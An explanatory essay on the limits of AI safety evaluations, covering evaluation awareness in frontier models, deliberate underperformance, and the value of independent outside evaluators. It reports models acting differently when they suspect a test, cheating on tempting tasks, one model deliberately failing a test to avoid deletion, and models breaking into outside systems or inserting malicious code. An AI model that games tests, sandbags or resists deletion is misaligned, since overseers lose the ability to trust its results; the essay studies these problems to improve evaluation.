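A test can be too easy to show what a model can't do. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper bound without harder tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes in an open-ended task and on information from Anthropic.

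A difficult test can also measure the wrong thing. A model may answer every question about virology correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment, or it may do badly on the questions but do well once it can search for papers and run software. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra showed clear gains in agent work but not in every test of knowledge.

Tests of behavior can also miss serious problems. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and described how hard it is to build tests that predict what models do in the real world.

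An evaluator can show such gaps by listing the steps to harm and the test for each. To attack a power company, T-1 would have to find a flaw, write a working attack, move through the network and evade its defenders. If the evaluator tested only the first two steps, it should report that nobody tested the others. Otherwise, a developer could present the result as evidence that T-1 can't carry out the whole attack.

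### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness has become very common in the most capable models. In one of UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the institute's December 2026 findings. Other methods give different figures because they measure different things:

- **Inspecting the model's internal activity.** cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness had influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. For three earlier models the share was between 32% and 36%.
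- **Asking the model.** IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations in UK AISI's tests, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.
- **Showing the model transcripts of tests and of real use.** Li and colleagues tried this with 12 models. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Opus 4.6, about 89%.

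Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Reading a model's reasoning misses any suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't write down. Asking the model whether it is being tested may itself raise the suspicion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a correct answer afterwards doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working.

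None of these figures shows that a model is hiding an ability. To hide one, a model has to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and make its poor performance look natural. A model that recognises a test may instead try harder or carry on as before.

A model's belief that it is in a test may also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that it thought nothing was real.

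Experiments on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured willingness to cheat rather than ability.

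*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI. All six did worse on safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and a correct description shifted the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model can therefore score low because it misunderstood the test, without trying to hide anything.

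Tests of dangerous capabilities may suffer less from this than tests of behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models reacted more strongly to safety tests than to capability tests. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), UK AISI reported at the end of 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. However, IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. An ordinary test of hacking skill doesn't give a model such an obvious reason to fail.

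If models suspect a test 96% of the time whether or not they have a hidden ability, suspicion isn't evidence either way. Failing easy tasks but solving hard ones of the same kind would be better evidence of a hidden ability, as would doing much better when the same task looks like ordinary work. For example, if T-1 solves 42 of 100 tasks presented as a test and 58 of 100 similar tasks presented as a customer's request, the difference is 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. T-1 probably does better when the tasks look like customer requests, but the evaluator can't yet tell by how much.

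A reassuring result is less reliable when the model suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often referred to being tested. Declining was better than publishing a good result it didn't trust. Developers could help by publishing comparisons like the one for T-1. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of a test without reporting how much, or in which direction, this changed its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but none under that title in its chapter on cybersecurity.

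Reading a model's reasoning will probably become less useful for detecting when it fails a test on purpose. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models had managed this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing might also decide to fail a test without showing it in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of being tested. Evaluators will therefore have more need to inspect a model's internal activity and train it further, since these methods don't depend on its written reasoning.

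### What a second evaluator adds

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often developers or outside evaluators detect dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer detects a dangerous capability with probability 0.7 and an outside evaluator detects it with probability 0.5.

| Assumption | Developer alone | Developer and outsider |
|---|---|---|
| They miss things independently | 0.70 | 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.85 |
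| The outsider catches only what the developer catches | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| They miss things independently, but the model hides the ability from both in one case in five | 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 |

The outsider is equally skilled in the first two rows but useless in the second, because its value depends on how many of the developer's misses it catches rather than how many capabilities it detects overall. If the developer detects 70 out of 100 dangerous capabilities and the outsider detects 50, together they could detect anywhere from 70 to 100. If the outsider uses the developer's own questions, prompts and tools, the combined total will probably be near 70, so a developer should prefer an evaluator with different methods, even a somewhat weaker one.

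A second evaluator also adds false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless models as having a dangerous capability, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag almost 10% of them. When the two disagree, someone has to find out which is right, and that takes time just before a release.

Adding evaluators helps less when a model hides its ability from everyone. In the third row of the table, a third independent evaluator with the same 0.5 detection rate would raise the total from 0.68 to 0.74, and adding more could never raise it above 0.80. If the developer instead let the two existing teams train the model further, and this halved the hidden cases to one in ten, the total would rise to about 0.77.
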